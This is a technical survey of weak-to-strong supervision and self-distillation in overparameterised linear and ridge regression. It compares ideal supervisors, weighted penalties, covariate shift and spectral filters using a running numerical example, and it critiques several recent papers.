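An ordinary penalty weights all coefficients equally. Wu and Xu let the weights differ, so the student minimises the squared errors plus μ Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ². This penalty is the closest counterpart to a supervisor whose gain can be set separately for each direction.

Giving direction i the weight vᵢ is equivalent to dividing feature i by √vᵢ, fitting with equal weights and converting the coefficients back. The weights therefore change the spectrum that the student works with. Weights equal to the variances λᵢ make all the rescaled variances equal, which minimises both Ω, at n/p, and the harm from label noise. The error from the signal is smallest when the weights are inversely proportional to the squared true coefficients, because the student then shrinks large coefficients least. Wu and Xu prove that these weights are best overall at any noise level if μ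 is also tuned.

In the running example, the best weights are 1/0.00125 for strong directions and 1/0.00167 for weak ones, if the coefficients within each group are about equal in size. These weights lower the noise-free risk only to 0.638.

Suppose the coefficients were independent Gaussian draws with the average sizes just given. The weighted ridge solution would then be the average of all coefficient vectors that fit the labels, weighted by their probability. That average minimises the expected squared error, so no method of learning from 100 true labels could have an average risk below 0.638. The best supervisor's student has a risk of 0.510, so its labels must contain information about b that 100 true labels do not, and tuning the student cannot supply that information. The supervisor removes most of the weak signal from each label, which requires knowing the weak coefficients.

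Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026) make a similar comparison in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures*, without assuming random coefficients. They consider every student that rescales the directions of its sample by a continuous function of the variance it observes there. Such functions are called spectral filters, and examples include ridge regression and gradient descent with early stopping. They prove that a tuned ridge penalty matches the best filter exactly when the true signal is spread over the variance levels in proportion to the number of directions at each level. An isotropic covariance meets this condition. So does the running example if the weak signal energy is 0.375, where the best penalty is zero and the risk is 0.5. In that case no filter can improve on the unpenalised student, but the best supervisor lowers the risk to 0.394.

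With power laws, one can see how the order changes with the signal. Take variances of 1/i², signal energies of i^(−β), no noise and far more features than examples. For true labels, the risk is proportional to

Ω^(−(β − 1))/(1 − Ω)

Ω is 1/2 without a penalty. A positive penalty lowers it, and a negative one raises it. The risk is lowest at Ω = (β − 1)/β, so the best penalty is positive for β below 2 and negative for β above 2. The table gives the remaining risk as a percentage of the risk with true labels and no penalty.

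| β | Best ordinary penalty, true labels | Best weighted penalty, true labels | Best supervisor, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 92% | 90% | 62% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 3 | 84% | 72% | 79% |
| 4 | 59% | 25% | 71% |

For β = 1.5, the exponent in the main example of Ildiz and colleagues, tuning the student recovers little of the supervisor's gain. Most of the error comes from directions in which the true labels carry almost no information, and the supervisor helps by removing those directions from the labels. For smoother signals, most of the error comes from shrinkage in directions the student could learn, which a suitable penalty corrects. An ordinary negative penalty does better than the best supervisor once β exceeds about 3.25.

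The weighted column requires knowing the size of each true coefficient, though not its sign. Wu and Xu point out that these sizes are hard to estimate, whereas the covariance can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone. They suggest setting the weights to a power of the variances and choosing the exponent on held-out data. In their simulations, these weights often did better than equal ones. This method tunes one more number than ordinary ridge regression, while the supervisor needs a coefficient for every direction.

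### Changing the supervisor is not changing the inputs

Weighted penalties rescale the student's features. One could also draw the training inputs from a different distribution, which is called covariate shift when the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Ildiz and colleagues equate this change with changing the supervisor, although the earlier example with a doubled feature showed that the two lead to different coefficients. A simple example also disproves their Observation 1, which states the equivalence in terms of risk. It claims that for any training and test covariances that share their eigen-directions, exactly one supervisor produces the same risk.

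Let the test features all have variance 1, with twice as many features as examples, no noise and a true coefficient of 1 along the first direction and 0 elsewhere. If the training inputs have the same distribution, no supervisor gets the student's risk below 0.5, because the covariance is isotropic and true labels are best. Now keep the true labels and draw training inputs with variance 100 along the first direction. The effective penalty is 1, so the student learns 100/101 of the coefficient on average. Proposition 1 of Patil and colleagues gives the total risk under covariate shift:

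(1/101)² + 100/101² = 1/101 ≈ 0.01

The first term is distortion and the second is scatter. This risk is far below the minimum of 0.5, so no supervisor can match it. The supervisor that Observation 1 gives as equivalent has a first coefficient of 10, the square root of 100. Its student learns 5 on average where the true value is 1, and has a risk of 41.

The gap in the proof is the claim that both students compute their coefficients in the same way. Both choose the smallest coefficients that fit the labels, but they apply this rule to different inputs. To make the first feature contribute 10, the student with the enlarged feature needs a coefficient of 1 and the other needs a coefficient of 10, so the rule favours different solutions.

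Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) do fit the student to the shifted features in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, the source of the model that Observation 1 refers to. They bound the student's risk when the training spectrum has a few strong directions and a very long, nearly flat tail. Each direction's contribution to the bounds scales with its test variance divided by its training variance. A shift can therefore help if the test inputs vary less than the training inputs along directions that matter, as in the example, where the ratio is 1/100. In their experiments on real images, blurring the test pictures made a linear model more accurate, and adding noise made it less accurate.

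The risk theorem, the keep-or-drop rule and the learning-curve exponents, like the best gains, do not depend on Observation 1, because they all concern a fixed input distribution. Two side remarks do depend on it. One is that the analysis of arbitrary supervisors also covers a supervisor fitted by regression on inputs from another distribution, followed by a student with unlimited data. Such a student copies its supervisor, so this is a case of covariate shift, which the formula of Patil and colleagues covers directly.

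Contrary to the other remark, covariate shift can improve the exponent of the learning curve, unlike a reshaped supervisor. With variances of 1/i², signal energies of i^(−6) and no noise, the risk falls as n^(−4) with true labels, and the best supervisor leaves that exponent unchanged. If the training inputs vary only along the first n directions, the n true labels determine the n coefficients exactly. The remaining error is the signal energy beyond direction n, which falls as n^(−5).

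## Supervisors that are themselves trained on data

A supervisor fitted to data by ridge regression can understate the weak directions, as the best supervisor does, but on average it cannot exaggerate the strong ones. It also passes its estimation errors on to the student. In the running example, a supervisor fitted without a penalty does not give its student a noticeably lower risk than true labels do, however many examples it learns from. A penalised supervisor with plenty of data lowers the student's risk from 0.643 to about 0.56, compared with 0.510 for the best supervisor.

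### Two rounds of shrinkage

Suppose the supervisor learns by ridgeless regression from m examples, whose labels come from the true coefficients b plus noise of variance σ_s². It then labels n fresh inputs for the student. The supervisor is now in the position that the student was in before. It keeps on average a fraction

rᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ_s)

of each true coefficient, where τ_s is the effective penalty set by its own sample size. The student shrinks what is left, so its average coefficient is sᵢrᵢbᵢ. With 100 examples in each stage of the running example, 64% of each strong coefficient and 4% of each weak one survive both rounds.

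The supervisor's coefficients also scatter. Let E_s be its mean squared error on new true labels, including their noise. By the earlier risk formula, the scatter along direction i contributes rᵢ²E_s/m to the supervisor's error. If the inputs have the same covariance in both stages, the student's risk is

R = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ²(1 − sᵢrᵢ)² + (E_s/m) Σᵢ sᵢ²rᵢ² + [Ω/(1 − Ω)] × [σ² + Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)²rᵢ²(λᵢbᵢ² + E_s/m)]

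The first sum is the bias from the two rounds of shrinkage. The second is the part of the supervisor's variance that passes to the student. The last term is the student's own variance, which now also depends on the supervisor's errors, because the errors that the student cannot learn act as noise in its training labels.

Ildiz and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 2, which also lets the two stages have different covariances. The error bound has the same form as in Theorem 1, and both stages must meet that theorem's conditions. (One step of the proof treats the product of two projections as a projection, which is not true in general. The step only has to limit the length of the coefficients, and projecting twice cannot lengthen them, so the flaw affects at most the constant.)

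They checked the formula in simulations with 100 features, raising m and n together from 1 to 100. As in their simulation with 1,000 features, the true coefficients were all 1 and α ranged from 0.5 to 2. The measured risks agreed well with the predicted ones. This agreement matters more than the theorem, whose error bound is again uninformative at this size. But because m and n were always equal, the simulations provide little evidence about supervisors with much more or much less data than their students.

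The formula can fill that gap for the running example. In the table, the student always has 100 examples, while the number of noise-free examples given to the supervisor increases.

| Supervisor's examples | Supervisor's own risk | Student's risk, ignoring the supervisor's scatter | Added by the supervisor's scatter | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.643 | 0.621 | 0.180 | 0.801 |
| 200 | 0.318 | 0.557 | 0.115 | 0.672 |
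| 300 | 0.098 | 0.597 | 0.048 | 0.645 |
| 350 or more | 0 | 0.643 | 0 | 0.643 |

The third column shows that a fitted supervisor has roughly the right shape. With 200 examples, it keeps 94% of each strong coefficient and 51% of each weak one. Without scatter, its student would easily beat the student trained on true labels, but the scatter more than cancels this advantage. A supervisor with enough data to make the scatter small also learns the weak directions, so its labels are nearly the true ones.

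### Why fitting cannot amplify

The fraction rᵢ is below 1 in every direction because τ_s is positive. Adding a ridge penalty to the supervisor raises τ_s and lowers every rᵢ. So if the two stages share their eigen-directions, a supervisor fitted with a penalty of zero or more has an average gain below 1 in every direction, while the best supervisor has gains above 1 wherever the student's learnability exceeds Ω.

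Negative penalties do not help much. When the supervisor has fewer examples than features, τ_s stays positive even at the most negative penalty for which the ridge formula works, so the gains λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ_s) stay below 1. The formula stops working when the supervisor's own Ω reaches 1, which happens before τ_s falls to 0, where Ω would be p/m > 1. When the supervisor has more examples than features, τ_s can be negative and the gains can exceed 1, but they are then largest for the directions with the least variance, which the best supervisor shrinks.

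Scatter cannot make up for the missing amplification, because it only adds to the student's risk. No such supervisor can therefore bring the student's risk below what the best gains of at most 1 would give. In the running example, these gains are 1 for the strong directions and 0.37 for the weak ones. They lower the student's risk to 0.535, which achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement.

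The effect of the limit depends on the signal. For power-law spectra with variances of 1/i² and signal energies of i^(−1.5), amplification accounts for only 2% of the best supervisor's gain, so a supervisor that can only shrink loses almost none of it. Such a supervisor loses at least half the gain if the signal energies fall as i^(−3), and practically all of it if they fall as i^(−6).

Ridge regression does not quite reach a risk of 0.535 in the running example, because it cannot shrink the weak coefficients without also shrinking the strong ones a little. With unlimited data, the best penalty for the supervisor is about 1. This penalty keeps 94% of each strong coefficient and half of each weak one, and the student's risk is 0.557.

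A supervisor with 1,000 noise-free examples comes close to this. Without a penalty, it recovers b exactly, and its student has the usual risk of 0.643. With a penalty of 0.8, the supervisor's own risk rises from 0 to 0.146, but its student's risk falls to 0.567. Anyone who tuned the supervisor for its own accuracy would therefore choose no penalty and get a student with higher risk.

Rescaling the supervisor's predictions after the fit can also provide amplification. If the supervisor has unlimited data and a penalty of 2.8, multiplying all its predictions by 1.4 gives exactly the best gains, 1.19 and 0.37. The match is exact only because the running example has two levels of variance. On a smooth spectrum, the gains of a rescaled ridge supervisor keep rising towards the strongest direction, while the best gains peak in the middle of the spectrum and then fall back to 1.

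### How much data the supervisor needs

If the supervisor uses every feature, has more examples than features and has no penalty, its student cannot beat the true-label student. This is Proposition 17 of Ildiz and colleagues. Such a supervisor does not shrink anything, so its labels are the true ones plus estimation error, and the error can only hurt. (The printed statement has the inequalities between examples and features the wrong way round, but the proof uses them correctly.)

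A supervisor that uses only the right features can do better. The paper's Corollary 3 states that if dropping certain directions from the true coefficients would help the student, then a supervisor fitted to the remaining directions also helps, provided it has enough examples. The corollary does not specify how many are enough.

In the running example, the supervisor would fit the 50 strong directions by least squares. The model of Ildiz and colleagues leaves the weak signal out of this supervisor's training labels. Real labels would contain it, and it would act as noise of variance 0.5. Each strong direction would then add 0.5/(m − 51) to the supervisor's error, and the student's risk would be about

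0.571 + 16.8/(m − 51)

This falls below 0.643 once the supervisor has about 290 examples, nearly three times as many as the student.

But 290 true labels would help the student far more if it could train on them directly. Doing so without a penalty would give it a risk of about 0.12. Ildiz and colleagues say weak-to-strong training can beat true labels "under the same data budget", where the budget includes only the student's n labels. That covers all the labels used with an ideal supervisor, but a fitted one also needs m true labels for its own training. The comparison then makes sense only if the student cannot use those m labels, for example because someone shares a model but not its training data.

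### Students that filter their supervisor's noise

A student can have lower risk than its supervisor when the supervisor's training labels are noisy enough. In the running example, with 100 examples in each stage and no fresh noise added to the supervisor's predictions, each unit of noise variance in the supervisor's training labels adds 0.79 to the supervisor's risk but only 0.50 to the student's, because the student shrinks the supervisor's errors. The student also shrinks the signal a second time, so it does worse than its supervisor when the noise variance is below about 0.55 and better when it is above. At a noise variance of 1, the supervisor's risk is 1.43 and the student's is 1.30.

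The supervisor here is the same as a student trained on 100 noisy true labels, so the second stage also improves on direct training, using only 100 more unlabelled inputs. A penalty would filter out much of the noise more simply. At a noise variance of 0.5, the two-stage student has a risk of 1.05, compared with 0.85 for a student trained on the noisy true labels with the best penalty.

Filtering can be much stronger if the two models rely on different features. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study ridgeless regression in which each model's relevant features span only a few dimensions, d_w for the supervisor and d_s for the student. Both models have more examples than relevant dimensions, so neither shrinks anything, and both represent the task almost perfectly. The error then comes mainly from noise in the supervisor's m labels. The supervisor's error is proportional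 to d_w/m, and the student's is proportional to

d_o/m + (d_s/n) × (d_w − d_o)/m

where d_o measures the overlap between the two sets of dimensions. Suppose the supervisor uses 50 dimensions, the student uses 20, the overlap is 5 and the student has 200 examples. The student's error is then proportional to 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9.5, compared with 50 for the supervisor.

The student copies the supervisor's errors where their features overlap. The supervisor's other errors look like independent label noise, which averages out over many examples. Dong and colleagues give the example of a supervisor that recognises a car's brand from the shape of the body and a student that recognises it from the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about body shapes have little to do with logos, so the student does not learn them. They also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2025), in which students gained more from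 weak supervisors that were less similar to them.

This explains how a student can beat a noisy supervisor, but none of it reshapes the signal or gives a reason to prefer that supervisor to clean true labels.

### Learning by stochastic gradient descent

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues analyse both weak and strong supervisors for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each example. Their models see each example only once. Such a model learns the high-variance directions first, so the number of examples limits how many of the lower-variance directions it learns.

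Their Theorem 1 bounds the student's risk in terms of this depth. The student copies the supervisor's errors in full above it, but only a small fraction of them below it, where the student has hardly moved from zero. The bound also has a term for features that the student has and the supervisor lacks. If the true signal uses those features, the student cannot learn that part of the signal from the supervisor's labels, even with unlimited data. In the truncation result, by contrast, leaving out signal helped because the student had too few examples to learn it.

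For weak supervisors, the analysis assumes that both models can represent the truth and that the true signal lies entirely in the leading directions. Everything the supervisor learns in the tail is then noise, and a student that stops early avoids fitting most of it, like the early-stopped students of Oliveira and Paquette. If the variances fall as 1/i² for both models, the bound on the supervisor's risk falls as m^(−1/2) and the bound on the student's as m^(−0.9), ignoring logarithms. In the limit, the student closes the whole gap to the true-label student, but the theorem does not show that it does better.

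Part of this advantage arises because the supervisor is untuned. The student's stopping time suits the task, but the supervisor's step size is not adjusted for how few directions matter. A supervisor with a smaller step size would have learned less of the noise.

A strong supervisor helps in a different way, by learning directions further down the spectrum than the student could on its own. Suppose the variances of the supervisor's features fall as 1/i² and those of the student's as 1/i³. From a million true labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, the supervisor learns about 1,000 directions and the student would learn about 100. If the student instead trains on unlimited inputs labelled by the supervisor, it also learns about 1,000. If the signal in the unlearned directions is inversely proportional to the number learned, the student's risk is ten times lower than it would be with the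 true labels, and this ratio grows with the number of true labels.

This comparison is fairer than the one in the two-stage regression model in that the supervisor and the true-label student learn from the same number of true labels. However, the supervised student also gets unlimited unlabelled inputs. It benefits because its supervisor is accurate in directions that the student would otherwise miss, so this mechanism does not favour a less accurate supervisor.

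### Evidence from image networks

Ildiz and colleagues ran their image experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The supervisors were three convolutional networks with 28,286, 58,342 and 127,094 parameters, which differed only in the number of channels per layer. The student, ResNet-50, unsurprisingly beat all three, since it has more than 20 million parameters and had already learned from other images.

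No student trained on a supervisor's labels outperformed one trained on true labels, which is the more informative result. Ildiz and colleagues attribute this to the supervisors' poor feature selection, but they did not measure which features the supervisors kept or test a supervisor that selected features correctly.

The two-stage formula suggests other explanations. Even a supervisor with the right features has to be accurate enough on them, and the small networks may have made too many mistakes. The experiment also used the same training images in both stages, whereas the theory assumes fresh inputs for the student. With shared inputs, a ridgeless student would reproduce a ridgeless supervisor that used the same features. A better test would fit supervisors on different numbers of leading directions of the student's own features and check whether an intermediate number gives a better student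 than true labels do.

When Wu and colleagues trained networks to estimate people's ages from photographs, every student did better with a supervisor's predictions than with the recorded ages. The supervisor was a large vision transformer, and the students were smaller pretrained networks in which only the last layer was trained. The gain was larger when the variances of the student's features fell more steeply than the supervisor's. This fits their account of strong supervisors. But recorded ages are a noisy guide to how old a face looks, and the supervisor's predictions probably remove some of that noise, a benefit that Ildiz and colleagues deliberately exclude from their regression model.

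Neither experiment holds the student fixed while making its supervisor less accurate in the way the theory recommends. The theory predicts that this can improve the student, as adding a penalty to the 1,000-example supervisor does in the running example, but that prediction remains untested in these networks.

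## Self-distillation as a way to shape the spectrum without knowing the truth

Self-distillation trains a student on its own earlier predictions. In ridge regression, one fits the labels once, mixes the predictions with the original labels, and fits the same examples again using the mixture as labels. This changes how strongly the student shrinks each direction in its data without requiring the true coefficients. When the features vary unevenly, self-distillation can do better than ridge regression with the best penalty, but it can't always match the best supervisor. In the running example without noise, no amount of self-distillation lowers the student's risk below 0.638, while the best supervisor lowers it to 0.510.

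### What one refit changes

Ridge regression acts separately on each eigen-direction of the sample. These directions are the perpendicular axes along which the n observed inputs are uncorrelated. If the inputs have variance v along one of them, ridge regression with penalty μ multiplies the least-squares coefficient for that direction by v/(v + μ). This is the same as multiplying the average product of label and feature by 1/(v + μ), which is called the spectral filter of ridge regression.

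Suppose the first fit has penalty μ₀ and gives predictions ŷ. The second fit has penalty μ₁ and learns from the labels (1 − ξ)y + ξŷ, where ξ is the mixing weight. Because ridge regression is linear in the labels, the two parts simply add up. The original labels contribute (1 − ξ)/(v + μ₁) to the new filter. The predictions retain only a fraction v/(v + μ₀) of what the labels held along this direction, so they contribute ξv/[(v + μ₀)(v + μ₁)]. The sum is

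[v + (1 − ξ)μ₀] / [(v + μ₀)(v + μ₁)]

This filter has three numbers to tune, compared with one in plain ridge regression. But without a ridge penalty, a student with more features than examples reproduces its labels exactly, so ŷ equals y and mixing them changes nothing.

The table shows the fraction of the least-squares coefficient that remains when both penalties are 1.

| Mixing weight ξ | v = 1 | v = 4 | v = 16 |
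|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain ridge) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| −3 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.11 |

With a weight of 1, the student learns only from its own predictions and shrinks everything twice. A weight above 1 subtracts some of the original labels. A negative weight subtracts some of the predictions instead, which exaggerates what the first fit missed. At a weight of −3, the filter amplifies every direction in the table. It peaks at 1.33 when v = 2 and falls back towards 1 for larger variances. The best supervisor's gains also peak in the middle of the spectrum, but they multiply the true coefficients rather than the fitted ones.

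### Repeated refits

If every fit uses the same penalty, each refit adds another power of v/(v + μ) to the filter, with its own weight. With enough refits, the filter can take the best value at each sample variance. In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) prove that r refits are enough if the variances are all different, where r is the number of directions in which the sample varies.

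Pareek and colleagues score the student on its own training inputs, which makes the problem easier because only the sample's directions matter. Along a direction with true coefficient θ, the best fraction to keep is θ²/(θ² + σ²/(nv)). The advantage over ridge regression is greatest when the truth lies along a single direction. The best filter keeps that direction and removes the rest, so the error is at most σ²/n, the noise in one coefficient. In cases they construct, ridge regression has an error of at least 0.98rσ²/n, even with the best penalty. They also prove that the error of a single refit can exceed that of r refits by a factor of about r/517, which guarantees an advantage for repeated refitting only when r exceeds about 517.

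If the sample variances are all equal, or if the truth is spread equally over all the directions, refitting gains nothing over tuned ridge regression. Refitting seems to help on some real datasets but not on others. On a dataset of air-quality measurements, the test error was 2.01 with the best ridge penalty, 1.99 after one refit and 1.06 after two. The best weights for this dataset were −0.9 and −16.2, far outside the usual range of 0 to 1. On a dataset of household energy use, neither one refit nor two improved on ridge regression.

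### Correcting a badly chosen penalty

After a single refit with the same penalty, the second fit's predictions differ from the first's by μ times the rate at which the first fit changes as its penalty increases. Mixing therefore moves the student along the tangent to the path that ridge regression follows as the penalty varies. A positive weight acts roughly like a larger penalty, and a negative weight like a smaller one.

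From this, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, derive the student's lowest possible risk after one refit:

R(μ) − μ²R′(μ)²/(4D)

Here R(μ) is the risk of the first fit, R′(μ) is the slope of the risk as the penalty changes, and D is the average squared difference between the two fits' predictions on new data. The refit with the best weight improves on the first fit at every positive penalty where the risk curve is not flat. The best weight is positive if a larger penalty would lower the risk and negative if a smaller one would. The result holds for any training set and any test distribution, and doesn't assume the true relation is linear.

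In the running example with noise variance 0.5, a student with a penalty of 1 has a risk of 0.910. The formulas of Dang and colleagues give a best mixing weight of 1.68, which lowers the risk to 0.857. Here self-distillation mostly makes up for a poor choice of penalty, since raising the penalty to about 4.2 would have lowered the risk to 0.850 without any refit.

The risk curve is flat at the best penalty, so a refit with that penalty gains nothing. A refit with a different penalty may still beat the best plain fit. Dang and colleagues prove that it does if the risk curve bends sharply enough at its minimum, that is, if D is less than μ²R″(μ)/2. Two of their four real datasets met this condition, and self-distillation beat tuned ridge regression on only those two.

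The best weight depends on the risks of the two fits and on how closely their errors agree. Dang and colleagues estimate all three from the training residuals using generalized cross-validation, which corrects for a model fitting its own training data too closely. Their method needs only two fits, with no held-out data and no retraining for each candidate weight.

### The best filter when a few directions stand out

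In *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) ask which spectral filter would be best if we could choose any. Their class of spectral shrinkage estimators contains every method whose filter is continuous wherever sample variances occur. Ridgeless regression and principal components regression, which keeps only the highest-variance directions of the sample, are limits of estimators in this class.

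Their main results concern a spiked covariance, where all feature variances are equal except for s larger ones. The numbers of features and examples grow together, while s stays fixed. The best filter is then a ratio of two polynomials, with a numerator of degree s and a denominator of degree s + 1. One refit produces a ratio of degree 1 over degree 2, and each further refit raises both degrees by one. So s refits are enough if each has its own penalty and weight, and fewer are generally not enough. Exactly s of the s + 1 penalties are negative.

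Fewer refits may be enough if two of the larger variances are equal or if the truth lies entirely along the spikes.

One setting that Lecoiu and colleagues plot shows the purpose of the negative penalties. It has three times as many features as examples, noise variance 16, and a true coefficient vector of length 8, with a component of 6 along a single spike. Let the variance be 11 along the spike and 1 elsewhere. Nearly all the nonzero sample variances then lie between 0.5 and 7.5, with one outlier at 14.3. The best filter keeps the following fractions of the least-squares coefficients.

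| Sample variance | Best ridge penalty | Best filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 14.3 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

Ridge regression has to use almost no penalty here, because a larger one would shrink the spike, which carries most of the signal. The best filter shrinks the noisy low-variance directions heavily and amplifies the spike. It lowers the risk by 26%, from 40.7 to 30.1.

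To produce this filter by self-distillation, the first fit needs a penalty of −18.2, the second needs a penalty of 1.35, and the first fit's predictions need a weight of −0.07. The first fit would predict badly on its own, because it multiplies the least-squares coefficient along the outlying direction by 14.3/(14.3 − 18.2), or about −3.7. At a variance of 4 the factor is only −0.3, so subtracting a small amount of the first fit enlarges the coefficient along the outlying direction and barely affects the others.

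### How much the best filter gains

Lecoiu and colleagues compare the best filter with the best ridge penalty over a range of spike strengths. The table gives the largest risk reduction in each of four settings, calculated from the limiting formulas.

| Spikes | Features per example | Largest reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 2 | 7 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 12% |

The gains are larger when features outnumber examples. With a single spike they nearly vanish as its variance approaches that of the other directions.

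A simulation with 700 examples, 1,400 features and one spike is consistent with this. Averaged over 40 runs, self-distillation had the lowest risk at every spike strength. Principal components regression with one component beat tuned ridge regression only when the spike's variance was at least about ten times that of the other directions, and ridgeless regression did poorly throughout. However, the self-distilled student used the optimal penalties and weight, which depend on the true coefficients. The simulation therefore shows the best filter's performance, and someone who had to estimate the penalties and weight would do somewhat worse.

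In the spiked setting, Lecoiu and colleagues also prove that the best filter has strictly lower risk than both ridgeless regression and principal components regression. In the example above, ridgeless regression has a risk of 40.7, and keeping only the outlying direction gives a risk of 60.3, which is double the best filter's.

*Principal Component Regression Dominates all Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression* (Kim, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the best cut-off, the risk of principal component regression is at most a constant multiple of the risk of any filter that keeps a larger fraction of the coefficient at larger variances and never more than the whole coefficient. This is compatible with the example above, because a constant multiple allows a difference of 26%, or even a factor of two. The best filter in the example is also outside this class, because it keeps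 1.22 times a coefficient. In some problems, principal component regression does better than ridge regression by a factor that grows like √n, because it can remove directions that ridge regression has to fit in part.

### Choosing the filter from data

Real spectra rarely consist of a few spikes with all other variances equal. For general covariances, Lecoiu and colleagues prove that self-distillation approaches the lowest risk of any continuous filter as the number of refits grows. Every fit can use the same positive penalty, such as 1, so negative penalties are unnecessary. The filter is then a polynomial in v/(v + μ), apart from a fixed factor, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval. The theorem requires the feature variances to stay between two positive bounds, which excludes power-law spectra with an unlimited number of directions.

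Generalized cross-validation is again used to choose the weights. For a fixed penalty, the estimated risk is a quadratic function of the weights, so a single minimisation finds them all. If the number of refits grows slowly enough, for example as log n, the student's risk approaches that of the best continuous filter.

The shape of the filter is what matters, and self-distillation is only one way to produce it. Lu, Goodhill and Hu (2026), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*, choose a polynomial filter directly, by minimising the error on each example when that example is left out of the fit. Their method also approaches the lowest risk when the best filter is smooth enough, and it predicted better than competing filters on most of their tasks with single-cell and brain recordings. Lecoiu and colleagues leave open whether self-distillation has any advantage over fitting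 the filter directly.

### Compared with the best supervisor

Constructing the supervisor of Ildiz and colleagues requires knowing the true coefficient along every direction. Self-distillation avoids this because it has only a few penalties and weights, which can be chosen from the data. However, it gives the student no information about b beyond what its n labels contain.

In the running example, self-distillation can barely improve on plain ridge regression, which has a risk of 0.642. However many refits it uses, self-distillation can't get below 0.638, the limit for learning from 100 noise-free labels with random true coefficients. This limit applies because a filter's risk depends only on how the signal energy is divided between the two groups. The best supervisor gets below the limit mainly by removing weak signal from the labels, which no filter can do.

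If the weak directions carry no signal, the order reverses and self-distillation beats the best supervisor. That supervisor multiplies every true label by 1.19, which doesn't require knowing b. One step of self-distillation with a penalty of 0.6 and a mixing weight of −6 gives a risk of 0.033, compared with 0.047 for the supervisor's student and 0.045 for plain ridge regression with the best penalty. Here there is no weak signal to remove from the labels, so a student that can treat its sample directions differently does better than one that fits ideal labels without a penalty.

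The two methods also act along different directions. A supervisor's gains apply to the eigen-directions of the population, so it can leave out exactly the 300 weak ones. Self-distillation's filter applies to the directions in which the sample varies. The running example has only 100 of these, and each mixes strong and weak features that the filter can shrink or enlarge together but cannot separate. In the spiked example, the outlying sample direction captures only about 75% of the squared length of the true spike. The best filter partly compensates by amplifying what remains, much as the best supervisor enlarges coefficients that its student will shrink.

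Finally, the supervisor labels fresh inputs, whereas self-distillation reuses the old ones. Dang and colleagues compare the two when all variances are equal, the true coefficients are random and both fits have the same number of examples. They mix each refit's predictions with those of the first fit, using the best weight, and find that reusing the old inputs is at least as good as using fresh ones at every penalty. They leave open what happens when fresh inputs are much more plentiful.

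### When all directions vary equally

Lecoiu and colleagues find that when the covariance is isotropic, the best filter is ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of (p/n)σ²/‖b‖². Self-distillation can then improve a badly tuned student but not a well-tuned one. Without noise, the best penalty is zero, which gives the ridgeless student. Ildiz and colleagues found that no supervisor improves on the true labels for this student. Both kinds of reshaping can therefore improve on it only when some directions differ in variance.

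The reasons differ, however. Reshaped labels fail because training the ridgeless student on true labels already gives the closest point to b that it can reach. Filters fail because the sample variances, which differ by chance even when the population variances are equal, carry no information about where the true coefficients are large.

The two results also differ when there is noise. A supervisor can enlarge the signal in the labels without enlarging their noise, but self-distillation starts from labels that already contain noise, so any rescaling affects both.

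## When a deliberately imperfect supervisor is justified

Deliberately distorting labels is justified only if four conditions hold: the student errs in a predictable way, labels can offset the error, the supervisor knows enough to choose those labels, and nobody can correct the student with less effort. In the regression model, the first two almost always hold when features outnumber examples and differ in variance. The other two often fail. In the running example, adding a third more true labels would help the student as much as the best supervisor does.

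### Accuracy and usefulness

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its student will do. The table compares five supervisors in the running example, with 100 noise-free examples.

| Supervisor | Strong gain | Weak gain | Supervisor's own error | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.643 |
| Truncated | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| The best | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.236 | 0.510 |
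| Truncated and exaggerated | 1.3 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.555 |
| Errors of the best supervisor's size, random signs | 0.81 or 1.19 | 0.37 or 1.63 | 0.236 | 0.776 |

The last supervisor is exactly as inaccurate as the best one, direction by direction, but each error is equally likely to go either way. On average, this raises the student's risk by 0.133, which is exactly as much as the best supervisor lowers it. If the gain along a direction moves from 1 to 1 + δ, the student's risk changes, per unit of signal energy, by

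[sᵢ² + k(1 − sᵢ)²] × [δ² − 2δ(gᵢ − 1)]

where gᵢ is the best gain and k is Ω/(1 − Ω), as before. The δ² is a cost that every error carries, whatever its sign. The other term is a benefit if the error points towards the best gain, and a further cost if it points away. For the best supervisor, δ equals gᵢ − 1 and the benefit is twice the cost. With random signs the benefit averages out to zero and the cost remains. The theory therefore supports a particular pattern of error, and ordinary mistakes of the same size do as much harm as that pattern does good.

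None of the first three students predicts better than its supervisor, but the fourth does. The formula for the student's risk shows when this can happen. Without label noise, and for any positive gain g, the student's risk along a direction is below the supervisor's error when

g × [1 + sᵢ − k(1 − sᵢ)] > 2

The bracket is always less than 2 because sᵢ is less than 1. The gain must therefore be above 1, so a ridgeless student can improve on its supervisor only along directions that the supervisor exaggerates (or gets backwards). Substituting the best gain into the inequality gives the earlier condition, sᵢ > 2Ω. In the running example, a strong direction needs a gain of at least 1.22, but the best gain is only 1.19. Changing the sample size would not help, since the strong directions' learnability never exceeds about 91% of 2Ω.

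With a strong gain of 1.3, the student's average strong coefficient is 1.04 times the true one. If the supervisor also drops the weak directions, its student beats both the supervisor (0.555 against 0.590) and the true-label student, which is weak-to-strong generalization in both senses. The best supervisor is still more accurate than this one and has a better student, although that student doesn't beat its supervisor.

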